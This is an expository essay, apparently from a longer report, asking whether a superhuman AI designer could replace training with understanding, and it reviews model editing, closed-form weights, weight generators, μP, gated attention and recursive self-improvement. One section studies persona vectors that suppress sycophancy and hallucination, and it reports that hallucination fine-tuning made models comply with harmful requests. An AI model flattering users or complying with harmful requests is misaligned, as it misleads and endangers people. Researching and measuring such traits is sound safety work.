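Steering uses interpretability to control a model without changing its weights. Many experiments use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a model's internal signals into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label the features by looking at the text that activates them. They can then make the model write about a subject by strengthening the matching feature while the model runs.

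*AxBench* (2025) compared steering of this kind with other methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and found that even simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders. In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that the benchmark had underestimated the features. When they used supervised methods to select and label the features, steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

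The models and the steering task were the same kind as before, so much of the improvement seems to come from better knowledge of what the features do. That is encouraging for a designer who understands networks better than people do. But steering with the better labels only came close to fine-tuning, the labels required supervision, and the features came from a training run.

### Shared weights or poor understanding

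Edits might fail because each weight serves many purposes, so no change can be confined to one fact. This would limit even a superhuman designer. Or edits might fail because people don't yet understand networks well enough to choose the right changes, a problem a superhuman designer could overcome.

The small example shows that shared weights can be a real limit. Keeping the two old values requires weights of exactly 3 and 5, and those weights always give 8 for the new key. No amount of intelligence can find two weights that give 10. But a designer who may add a unit can solve the problem:

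output = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The new unit outputs 1 for the key (1, 1) and 0 for the other two keys, so the old values stay at 3 and 5, and the new one is 10. The limit therefore applies to a particular kind of edit, and a designer who can change the architecture can avoid it.

GRACE, an editor that stores corrections outside the original weights, shows why this is harder in a language model. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it left unrelated answers intact after 1,000 edits. But when the researchers put task instructions before the question, its success rate with single edits on Llama-3-8B fell from 99.2% to 0.3%, even when they cut the answer off at the right length. The method could not detect when its corrections applied, and solving that requires a better understanding of how the model represents the meaning of a question.

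Ren and colleagues make the most detailed case that the problem lies in the network itself. They point out that a model's internal signals are much stronger in some directions than in others. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the signal in the strongest direction is about 40 million times that in the weakest. Relative to the existing signal, a change of a given size is therefore about 40 million times larger in the weakest direction than in the strongest. Repeated edits can add up in the weak directions and distort what later layers receive.

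A large relative change in a direction with almost no signal would do little harm if that direction also had almost no influence on the model's answers, which may be the case. Ren and colleagues recognise this and call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis. They found that larger distortions went with less reliable edits for ROME and MEMIT, but not significantly for AlphaEdit. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead focus on the directions in which the weight matrices act most strongly. They associate these directions with general ability and report that protecting them helped through as many as 20,000 edits. The two accounts measure different things and could both be right, but researchers don't yet agree on what causes the damage.

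The success of fine-tuning is strong evidence that shared weights don't make good edits impossible. LocFT-BF changes the same kind of shared matrix as ROME, yet it added 100,000 answers with little loss of general ability, so there are weights that combine the new answers with the old abilities. Storage space doesn't seem to be the obstacle either, because at 2 bits per weight, 100,000 simple facts would fill less than a hundredth of a percent of a model with 8 billion weights. Liu and colleagues' improvement through better algebra is further evidence that sharing doesn't rule out good edits, because the weights were just as shared as before.

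Much of the damage therefore came from poor methods, so a better designer might do less damage. Cammarata and colleagues' hand-set curve detectors also suggest that people can rewrite part of a trained network once they understand it well. But editing wouldn't necessarily beat training. Fine-tuning found good weights without anyone having to understand how the model stores a fact, and it did so faster than MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

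A more informative test would replace the search inside ROME with a calculation. Someone who understood the model's internal code could write down the value for "is in Paris" directly, and the edit would then need only enough computation to read the key and apply the formula. If such edits also carried over to reworded questions and to reasoning, they could require less computation than fine-tuning. The reduction for each fact would be small, since fine-tuning already takes less than a second. It could be larger for an ability such as planning, but an ability is not a single value attached to a single key, and there is no obvious way to write an ability into the model with ROME's method.

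## Calculating weights without a training run

For some networks, people can already replace the search with a formula, which ROME does not do. These cases are the best support for the reply that a designer who understands a network can skip training. How strongly they support it depends on whether the formula removed the search, whether it removed the need for data, and whether the computation it avoided was moved elsewhere, such as into training another network.

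### Fitting a line

Least squares is the simplest case. Suppose a model outputs w · x, and the data are three points: x = 1 with answer 1, x = 2 with answer 3, and x = 3 with answer 7. No single weight fits all three, so the best w is the one with the smallest total squared error. The formula divides the sum of x · y by the sum of x²:

w = (1 + 6 + 21) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 28 / 14 = 2

Gradient-based training gets there in steps. The slope of half the squared error is 14w − 28, so with a step size of 0.05 each step is

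new w = w − 0.05 · (14w − 28)

Starting from 0, the weight goes to 1.4, 1.82, 1.946, 1.984 and 1.995. Each step removes 70% of the remaining distance to 2, so the weight gets closer to 2 without reaching it.

The formula exists because the slope is a straight-line function of w, so algebra can find the one value of w where it is zero. With more inputs, there is one such equation per weight, and the designer solves them together, much as Gaussian elimination solved parity. This removes the search but still requires data, because the 28 and the 14 come from the examples.

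Calculating weights with a formula doesn't always take less arithmetic than training. For a model with 1,000 inputs, the formula needs a table of a million sums, one for each pair of inputs. Filling the table takes about as much arithmetic as a few hundred training passes over the same data, so training takes less if it gets close enough in 50 passes.

Most networks also have several layers, whose weights multiply one another. The slopes are therefore not linear functions of the weights, and algebra can rarely find the weights. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that even with two layers, the course of training generally has no known exact solution. The known solutions require special conditions, such as squared error, inputs at right angles to one another and very small starting weights.

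### Word embeddings from counts

Researchers got past this obstacle on real text with word embeddings, which are lists of a few hundred numbers that each represent a word. Word2vec, from 2013, learns embeddings by telling real pairs of nearby words from random pairs. It scores a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training raises the scores of real pairs and lowers those of random ones. The finished embeddings can complete analogies. For example, the list for "king" minus the list for "man" plus the list for "woman" is close to the list for "queen".

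Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which scores this training aims for. Suppose a pair occurs a times in the text and b times among the random pairs. Training tries to maximise

a · log σ(s) + b · log σ(−s)

where s is the pair's score and σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns it into a probability. The slope is zero when σ(s) = a / (a + b), which gives

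s = log(a / b)

Suppose a text contains a million word pairs, of which 2,000 include "Canada" and 1,000 include "snow". In an equal number of random pairs, the two words would appear together about twice. If they appear together 20 times in the real pairs, the ideal score is log 10, or about 2.3. Counting gives the ideal score for every pair this way, with no training. Linguists already knew this quantity as pointwise mutual information.

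The table of scores still has to become embeddings. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words gives a table with 36 billion entries, far too many for the embeddings to reproduce exactly. A standard method called singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the short lists whose products come closest to the table in total squared error. It needs no step size and works from the counts alone.

Pairs that never occur together have an ideal score of minus infinity, so Levy and Goldberg replaced all negative scores with zero before compressing the table. The best SVD embeddings matched human ratings of word similarity slightly better than the best word2vec embeddings, with correlations of 0.691 and 0.666. On grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", word2vec did better, scoring 62.7% to SVD's 44.8%. Levy and Goldberg suspected that this was because word2vec's training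 gives more weight to frequent pairs, while SVD weights every entry equally.

They also found that a better solution to the training problem can give worse embeddings. The uncompressed table, with its negative scores set to zero, came within 0.0001% of the optimum for word2vec's objective, while word2vec itself was 6% to 7% away even with 1,000 numbers per word. But the table got only 46.6% on the grammatical analogies. A designer who calculates the exact optimum may therefore lose something useful that training adds by falling short.

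Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found a much better table. They replaced the objective with a simpler one that closely matches it when scores are small, and chose settings that make every entry count equally. The ideal score then becomes

s = (a − b) / (½(a + b))

For "Canada" and "snow" this is 18 / 11, or about 1.64. A pair that never occurs together now scores −2 instead of minus infinity, so such pairs no longer dominate the compression. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) compares the two formulas and shows that they differ very little for ordinary pairs. For example, a pair that occurs 10% more often than chance scores 0.0952 with the new formula and 0.0953 with the old one.

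Karkada and colleagues tested the tables on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word.

| How the embeddings were made | Analogies correct | Correlation with human similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Training (word2vec) | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Calculation from the new table | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Calculation from the old table, negative scores set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 |
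| Calculation from the old table | 8.4% | 0.448 |

Building and compressing the new table took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, which Karkada and colleagues say is often faster than training.

The theory also predicts when training will learn each thing. The embeddings pick up one direction at a time, and on Wikipedia the strongest three correspond to biography, government and geography. A direction of strength λ appears at about

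time = (1 / λ) · log(λ / v)

where v is the initial variance of the embeddings. If v is 0.0001, a direction of strength 10 appears at time 1.15 and one of strength 1 at time 9.2. So a designer can tell what a half-trained model would know without training it.

This is the strongest evidence for shortcuts in the section, because better theory raised the analogy score by almost 16 points over the older calculation, using the same text. But the theory came 12 years after word2vec, from analysing what gradient-based training does. Karkada and colleagues argue that the older calculation did badly because it ignored how training behaves when the embeddings are short. A superhuman designer might find such theories much faster, though it too might need trained models to study.

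The formula also depends on the special settings. With most other ways of weighting the pairs, finding the exact best embeddings is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But training doesn't solve this problem exactly either, and the approximation was nearly as good as word2vec. The larger limitation is that word2vec is a very simple network, with no units that switch on and off like those in the network with four weights.

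### ReduNet and CRATE

ReduNet applies the same idea to a deep network that classifies images. Chan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *ReduNet*, began by choosing a goal for the network's internal signals. Images of one class should lie close to a shared flat surface, and the surfaces for different classes should be at right angles. They measure progress by the number of bits needed to describe the signals to a fixed precision:

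rate reduction = bits for all images together − average bits within each class

The measure is large when the images as a whole are spread out but each class is compact.

Calculus gives the direction in which each image's signals should move to increase this number, and each layer of ReduNet makes one such move. Leaving out some constants, the signals z of an image change to

new z = z + η · (Ez − Cz)

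where η is the step size. The matrix E pushes images apart. It weakens directions that the training images already use, so if their squared signals add up to 9 in one direction and 0 in another, E (with its constant set to 1) multiplies the first by 1/10 and the second by 1. Each class has its own C, which picks out the part of a signal that doesn't fit the class, and subtracting it makes the class more compact. Both matrices come from a formula closely related to least squares.

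The designer calculates the matrices for one layer, passes the training images through it, and uses the results to calculate the matrices for the next layer. A new image has no label, so the network estimates its class from how well the image fits each class.

This construction avoids backpropagation, the usual method of computing gradients by passing errors back through the layers. But some search remains, because the gradient steps now change the signals instead of the weights, and each step becomes a layer.

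Chan and colleagues calculated the weights of a 30-layer ReduNet from 500 handwritten digits, and it classified 89.8% of the test images correctly. The same architecture with one extra layer, trained from random starting weights, got 93.2%. Training from the calculated weights gave 97.8%, so they were most useful as a better starting point for training.

The comparison is unfair to the construction, because the trained networks used the whole training set of 60,000 images. Getting 89.8% from 500 images is respectable, but it doesn't show that the construction would catch up if it used the rest. Handwritten digits are also an easy test, and even fixed wavelets did far better than the construction on them. Chan and colleagues expect the basic method to work when each class is close to a flat surface, and say that classes of real images have much more complicated shapes.

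Its successor is CRATE (Coding RATE Transformer), from *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023). Each layer again takes a calculated step towards a mathematical goal, which now also favours signals with few active parts. The derivation fixes the form of the layers, but gradient-based training sets the weights. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the forward pass improves the signals for a given set of surfaces, and backpropagation learns from the data which surfaces to use.

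CRATE probably went back to training because it couldn't rely on labels as ReduNet did. ReduNet used them to sort its examples into classes before calculating anything, but CRATE works with small pieces of an image, and nobody has labels for the surface each piece belongs to. The theory explains what to do once the surfaces are known, but finding them is most of the problem.

CRATE performs strongly on ImageNet, although its designers didn't try to match the best engineered transformers. Theory can therefore replace much of the trial and error in choosing an architecture, even when it can't be used to calculate the weights.

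### Networks that write weights

A weight generator learns to produce weights, so it doesn't need a theory of what they should be. One kind, the graph hypernetwork, takes a diagram of another network's architecture, with a node for each operation and a line for each connection between operations. It outputs all of that network's weights in one pass. Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures*, reported that the prediction took a fraction of a second, even without a graphics chip. For ResNet-50, a standard vision network with 24 million weights, the predicted weights gave 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where fully trained networks get well over 90%.

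The saving comes from the generator's own training. In *Can We Scale Transformers to Predict Parameters of Diverse ImageNet Models?* (2023), each training step samples a batch of labelled images and several architectures from a collection of a million. The generator writes weights for each sampled architecture, the resulting networks classify the images, and their errors determine how the generator's own weights change. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) points out that a generator trained this way is never given a correct set of weights. It learns only from how well its networks perform. When it is given a new architecture, it has already trained on the task's images, so only the architecture is new.

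Most recent generators write a small update to a language model that is already trained. They use LoRA, which leaves a matrix of weights W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, as *PRISP* (2026) sets out:

new W = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, so together they contain 32,768 numbers, or 1/512 as many.

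Text-to-LoRA (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) generates B and A from a plain-language description of the task. Charakorn and colleagues report that, after training on nine existing LoRA updates, the generator produced versions that performed as well as the originals on the matching tests. This mainly demonstrates compression, since the generator was trained on those same updates. Performance on unseen tasks is a better test of whether it can design weights. The generator did generalise to such tasks, and it improved as the number of training tasks grew, as trained networks usually do.

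In *Drag-and-Drop LLMs*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2025) generated weight updates from a few sample prompts for the new task, without answers, instead of from a description. Their generator produced an update in seconds, with up to 12,000 times less overhead than full fine-tuning. On unseen tasks, its updates performed up to 30% better on average than the strongest of the LoRA updates it was trained on. Those LoRA updates were made for other tasks, so the result doesn't show that the generator beats fine-tuning on the new task itself.

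The 12,000-fold saving also applies only once the generator exists. Let G be the computation needed to train it, g the computation for each use, and F the computation for one fine-tuning run. The generator saves computation overall after

N = G / (F − g)

tasks. If training it takes as much computation as 1,000 fine-tuning runs and each use takes almost none, it breaks even after about 1,000 tasks. G also has to include making the examples. Liang and colleagues trained on pairs of prompts and finished updates, and each finished update required its own training run.

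### Why generators write small updates

The size of the generator limits how many weights it can write. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a generator whose last layer multiplies an internal list of numbers by a large matrix to produce the update. If the list has 1,024 entries, each number in the update needs 1,024 weights in the generator. Writing the 32,768 numbers in the example above would take 33.6 million weights, twice as many as in the matrix that the update modifies. Writing all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model in the same way would take about 8 trillion.

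Generators can reduce this by reusing parts of their output layer, so Charakorn and colleagues tried several versions. But reuse has its own difficulties. For example, *LatentSkill* (2026) notes that Text-to-LoRA shares one generator across layers but doesn't explicitly model how those layers will interact.

The 2026 systems mostly widen the range of inputs. *vSFT* (2026) mentions generators that turn documents, code repositories and agents' skills into weight updates, and adds one that changes an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's conversational feedback. Training the generators also takes longer than before. The generator in *Parametric Skills* (2026) writes the update for a new skill in one pass, but it must first go through general pretraining and three more stages of training.

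*Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also brings back some search, using a generator that produces many different weight updates for the same task. Enlarging the generator from 25 million to 1 billion weights raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points when it produced one update for Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, but by only 0.9 points when it produced 64. Trying more candidates therefore closed most of the accuracy gap between the small generator and one 40 times as large.

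### How far each shortcut has scaled

The table applies the three questions to each method. The last column gives a scale each method has reached, whether or not the result matched training.

| Method | Is the search gone? | Is the data gone? | Where did the cost go? | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Yes | No | Into sums over pairs of inputs | One matrix at a time in models with billions of weights |
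| Word embeddings | Yes | No, but counts are enough | Into counting and compressing | 190 million weights |
| ReduNet | Partly, since gradient steps move the signals | No, and it needs labels | Into building each layer | Thousands of layers for artificial data, 40 for handwritten digits |
| CRATE | No | No | It stayed in training | ImageNet |
| Graph hypernetworks | Yes, for each new network | No, the generator trains on it first | Into training the generator | 774 million weights |
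| LoRA generators | Mostly, for each new task | No, the generator trains on it first | Into training the generator and often into making example updates | Small updates to a model with 8 billion weights |

The least-squares entry refers to editors such as MEMIT, which solve a least-squares problem for selected matrices but still search for the values to write. The 190 million weights are Levy and Goldberg's longest embeddings, which have 1,000 numbers for each of 189,533 words. The newer formula comes much closer to word2vec on analogies, but its demonstration was smaller, at 2 million weights. The figure for graph hypernetworks comes from *LoGAH* (2024), which trained its generator on small transformers and then predicted the weights of larger ones. Researchers mostly use such predictions as starting weights for further training. The figure for LoRA generators comes from Text-to-LoRA, which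 can write updates for Llama-3.1-8B.

All of the methods need data, as we would expect from the information argument. They differ more in how they affect the search for weights. Formulas remove the search when the network is simple enough for someone to solve, which so far has meant networks much simpler than a transformer. Generators work on larger networks, but they have to learn from earlier training runs. This fits the bitter lesson fairly well, because the method that works on the largest networks is itself a trained network.

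Word embeddings remain the best counterexample, and the method used to calculate them may work for other networks. Karkada and colleagues show how to derive a similar table for SimCLR, which trains vision networks by comparing images, although a full solution may need extra assumptions about the data. A stronger test would be a formula for the weights of a small transformer that predicts text. If the formula matched the results of training with less computation, including the computation spent finding it, it would be the first such result for the kind of network that modern AI systems use.

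## Using understanding to improve the training recipe

No formula yet replaces training for a transformer, but a superhuman designer might train its networks with far less compute because it understood what each choice in the training recipe would do. The information argument doesn't rule this out, because the recipe, apart from the training data, is a short program that someone can reason about.

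Human researchers have already improved training recipes by studying networks. Their results give some idea of how large the gains can be, though in some cases they found the improvement by trial and error and understood it only afterwards.

### Tuning a small model instead of a large one

The learning rate is the step size used in training, such as the one-tenth in the network with four weights. The best learning rate depends on a network's width, the number of units in each layer. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports training networks with 256 to 8,192 units per layer on CIFAR-10. The best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over this range, and the best rate for the narrowest network worked very badly on the widest. So developers couldn't simply tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. Tuning a model with billions of weights is too expensive, because each setting they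 try needs its own training run.

Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, solves this problem with mathematics. Consider a simple network with n inner units:

output = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + …) · x

In the standard set-up, each u starts as a random number with a typical size of 1, and each v with a typical size of 1/√n. A training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θu to each v and θv to each u, where θ depends on the example and the error. The output then gains the term

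θ · (u₁² + u₂² + …) · x

Each u² averages 1, so this term is about θ · n · x. If θ is 0.1, a step changes the output by about 10 · x in a network with 100 units and by about 1,000 · x in one with 10,000. Under μP, each v starts with a typical size of 1/n, the learning rate for the v's is n times smaller, and the rate for the u's is n times larger. The same step then changes the output by about 0.2 · x at either width.

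Similar rules for every kind of weight keep the effect of a training step roughly the same at all widths, so good settings for a narrow network also suit a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V*, researchers tuned a model with 40 million weights, then used those settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as pretraining, the main training run on general text. But developers tune their models with different amounts of care, so the comparison with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of μP.

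The theory behind μP came before the improvement, but it turned out to be partly wrong. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* that many openly documented language models use variants of μP. Its rules assume that updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than random starting weights do, and that this advantage grows with width. When Kosson and colleagues measured this alignment in language models, the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. After that, updates needed to be the same size relative to the weights at every width.

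Whether they did depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Later in training, the relative size of an update is proportional to

√(learning rate × weight decay)

If a network becomes four times as wide, μP divides the learning rate by four. With the same weight decay, relative updates become half as large. This agrees with the theory, but the best learning rate then transfers badly, as *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) had also found. Multiplying the weight decay by four keeps relative updates the same size, which contradicts the theory but works much better. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mostly acts as a warm-up, a period of smaller steps at the start of training, and that a stronger ordinary warm-up can largely replace it.

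New architectures also need new derivations. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out the rules for grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share some of their weights. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits a 2026 paper with the first formal proof that settings transfer across widths, but that proof covers only networks with purely linear layers. A superhuman designer could probably do this kind of mathematics much faster than people.

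### Copying a pattern from trained weights

Transformers learn poorly from small data sets unless they start from pretrained weights. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, looked for a pattern in such weights that they could write down by hand. In a vision transformer, the query and key matrices determine which parts of the image each attention head uses. In trained models, the product of these two matrices often had clearly positive numbers along its diagonal. The value and projection matrices determine what information the layer passes on, and their product had negative numbers on its diagonal.

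Trockman and Kolter built both patterns into the starting weights:

query × key = 0.7 · Z + 0.7 · I

value × projection = 0.4 · Z − 0.4 · I

Z is a matrix of random numbers, drawn separately for each product, and I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. SVD, the method used to compress word embeddings, then splits each product into two matrices. The positive diagonal and the position signals together make each image patch attend mainly to itself and its neighbours.

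These starting weights raised the accuracy of a small transformer on CIFAR-10 from 86.1% to 90.8%. In a similar test, they reached 91.4%, slightly above the 91.2% reached with attention weights copied from a model trained on ImageNet. So a formula with a few constants captured most of what made the trained attention weights a good starting point.

The gain was much smaller with a better recipe and longer training, which had already supplied most of the same benefit. On ImageNet, the formula raised accuracy from 67.8% to 71.9% with a simple recipe and 150 passes through the data, but only from 72.1% to 72.7% with a stronger recipe and 300 passes. The shorter run with the formula still almost matched the longer run without it, so the formula might save a good deal of computation.

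This is a form of hand-setting, since a designer chose the starting weights without using any data. But Trockman and Kolter found the pattern in networks that others had trained. They had not predicted it, and they describe the negative diagonal as somewhat surprising. In language models the pattern was less clear, its signs were often reversed, and the gains were smaller. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) reports that similar starting weights helped Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, learn to copy text much faster.

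### Attention sinks and gated attention

A head's attention to the tokens it can see must add up to 100%, so even when none of them is relevant, the attention has to go somewhere. It often goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, found that 46.7% of attention in one of the team's models went to the first token.

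The team's remedy was a gate, which multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1:

gated output = output · σ(x · w)

Here x is the signal at the current token, w contains weights learned in training, and σ is the same function word2vec uses to turn a score into a probability. A gate near 0 lets a head contribute almost nothing without a sink.

The table compares versions of a model with 15 billion weights. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

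| Version | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Gate on each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| Gate on the values, before attention combines them | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Gate on each head's output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% |

The best gate added about 200 million weights. Adding 400 million weights elsewhere in the ungated model lowered perplexity only to 5.964, so the gain wasn't simply due to size. Gates also made training more stable. At one high learning rate, training failed completely for an ungated model but worked well for the gated version. On a test of long texts, a gated and an ungated model scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, the length they had been trained on. After the team extended both to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one scored 31.7.

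Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants to find the best place for the gate, and developed most of their explanation afterwards. They attribute the gain to two effects. The gate separates two matrix multiplications that would otherwise amount to a single one, and its many values near zero filter out irrelevant information. Removing the attention sink explains at most part of the gain, because the limited gate produced almost half of the improvement in perplexity while leaving the sink nearly intact.

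The team also used its explanation to design a variant that put a simple non-linear function in the same place and added no weights. This lowered perplexity only to 5.975, so trying many variants had produced a better design than reasoning from the explanation. However, *Quantizable Transformers*, a 2023 paper that Qiu and colleagues name as the closest forerunner, had already made a diagnosis and used gates in smaller models to reduce extreme attention and extreme signals, so that the models' numbers could be stored less precisely.

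### Preventing a trait during fine-tuning

Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, use knowledge of a model's internal signals to control what it learns. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector is the difference between two averages:

vector = average signal with the trait − average signal without it

The trait might be sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Developers can reduce the trait by subtracting the vector while the model runs. To prevent fine-tuning from creating the trait, they instead add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

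Suppose a model's signal in the sycophancy direction is 1, and fitting some new data requires a signal of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the extra 4. If developers add 4 during training, the weights no longer need to change in that direction to fit the data, so the signal is still 1 after the developers remove the addition. If they add only 2, the weights learn the other 2, and the signal is 3 after the addition is removed.

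Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this method on three language models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned the models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), which raised the traits to between 89% and 100% on their scale. With the strongest steering, sycophancy was 28%, 60% and 76% in the three models. Hallucination fell much less and stayed between 70% and 95%. Scores on a broad knowledge test changed by at most about two points within each series of runs.

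The steering also changed behaviour it wasn't aimed at. The hallucination data had made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, and steering largely reversed this. For example, it cut one Qwen model's compliance rate from 72% to 4%, even though the model still hallucinated often. But steering against sycophancy raised the Llama model's compliance rate from 8% to 12%. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise. The large ones suggest that the hallucination vector also affects refusal, and that researchers can find a useful direction without knowing everything it does.

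Here the insight clearly came first, since the method depends on having found the direction. The method improves control over training but doesn't reduce its cost. Developers may also be able to find such directions before training ends. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from very early in pretraining could still steer the finished model.

### How much came from understanding

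Examples of successful insights can't show how much of AI's overall progress came from understanding, so researchers have to measure each improvement. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computation language models needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this by removing innovations from small models and measuring the loss. The innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total, and most gave less than twofold.

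Two other changes mattered more in large models. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. In small experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times to 29 times as performance improved. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a corrected rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data. The table gives Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for the scale of training in 2023.

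| Change | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the total. Neither required anyone to know what a particular weight does. Chinchilla scaling came from better measurements, which corrected a rule based on models that were too small. The transformer was a deliberate design, and it suits modern chips because it processes many tokens at once, but its full advantage appeared only as people trained larger models.

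These figures rely heavily on extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, objects that the study's conclusions reach about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings might have narrowed the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

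They ran no experiments on training data, which may have mattered more than model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At their largest scale, which is very small by industry standards, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the newer recipes helped mainly by making large training runs possible.

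Much of the progress in data also came from trial and error. One of the newest datasets is good partly because of a trained classifier that predicts which text will improve a model. Patel and Han report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt said automated researchers could make this kind of progress just by training models on different data and comparing them. A superhuman designer might therefore speed up work on data without understanding networks much better than people do.

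Greater computation contributed more at the frontier than shared algorithms or individual companies' methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the computation used to train the top models in its data rose by a factor of nearly 5,000, far more than its estimates of the gains from either. Both mattered much more for small models that reached a fixed level of performance.

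### What a better recipe could save

None of these improvements lets a designer skip training. A better recipe changes how much ability each unit of computation produces, so the reply accepts the central claim of the bitter-lesson argument. The reply can still be right that understanding would greatly speed up self-improvement. If a designer found all the changes in Gundlach and colleagues' total at once, the saving at 2023 scale would equal almost six years of growth in training budgets at the historical rate of 4.1 times a year.

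With much less computation, the same discoveries would be worth far less. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at only about 20 times for a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, which is about two years' growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show why this matters. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training, the usual assumption is

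capability = A · T

With A = 10 and T = 10, capability is 100, and making the algorithms ten times better raises it to 1,000. But if algorithms help only when there is enough computation to use them, an extreme version is

capability = min(A, T) · T

Capability then stays at 100 until T also rises. An AI that found much better algorithms would still have to wait for more chips.

The same work offers another explanation, more favourable to a superhuman designer. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their budgets were growing and they needed such algorithms. A designer with a fixed supply of chips would look for different ones. The historical record can't rule this out, because nobody has made a comparable effort to improve AI while computation stayed constant.

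Understanding would be especially valuable if it let researchers predict what will work at large scale. An idea that looks weak in a small model may be excellent in a large one, so researchers without a theory have to run large experiments. For a few settings, μP partly removes this need. Small artificial tasks may do something similar for architectures. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later instalment of Allen-Zhu's series, describes 64 training runs on models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights. Most of the gains predicted from the artificial tasks appeared at this scale, though ordinary tests of small models had not shown them. A predicted difference in multi-step reasoning did not appear, because none of the models learned from ordinary text to combine even two steps.

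Good predictions can save only the computation that experiments would have used. If a company's experiments take as much computation as its final training run, perfect predictions would halve the total. Any larger saving has to come from a recipe that makes the final run more efficient. In the budget model, this means the multiplier from design has to keep rising.

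## What AI systems change when they improve AI systems

AI systems can now run many of the experiments that improve training recipes, which gives us some direct evidence of how an AI improves an AI. The Gödel machine is the clearest design for a program that would make such improvements by reasoning alone. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will be an improvement.

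### Proving that a change will help

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the rewards, the cost of each computation and whatever its designers know about the environment. It generates pairs of a possible rewrite and a proof, until a proof establishes that

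value of making this rewrite now > value of leaving the code as it is

Here, value means the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher.

Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching further. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but the machine would soon find one worth 120 if it kept looking. Leaving the code alone is then worth about 120, so the statement that the first rewrite is better is false, and the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck in a local optimum, at least relative to its axioms and its initial method of searching for proofs.

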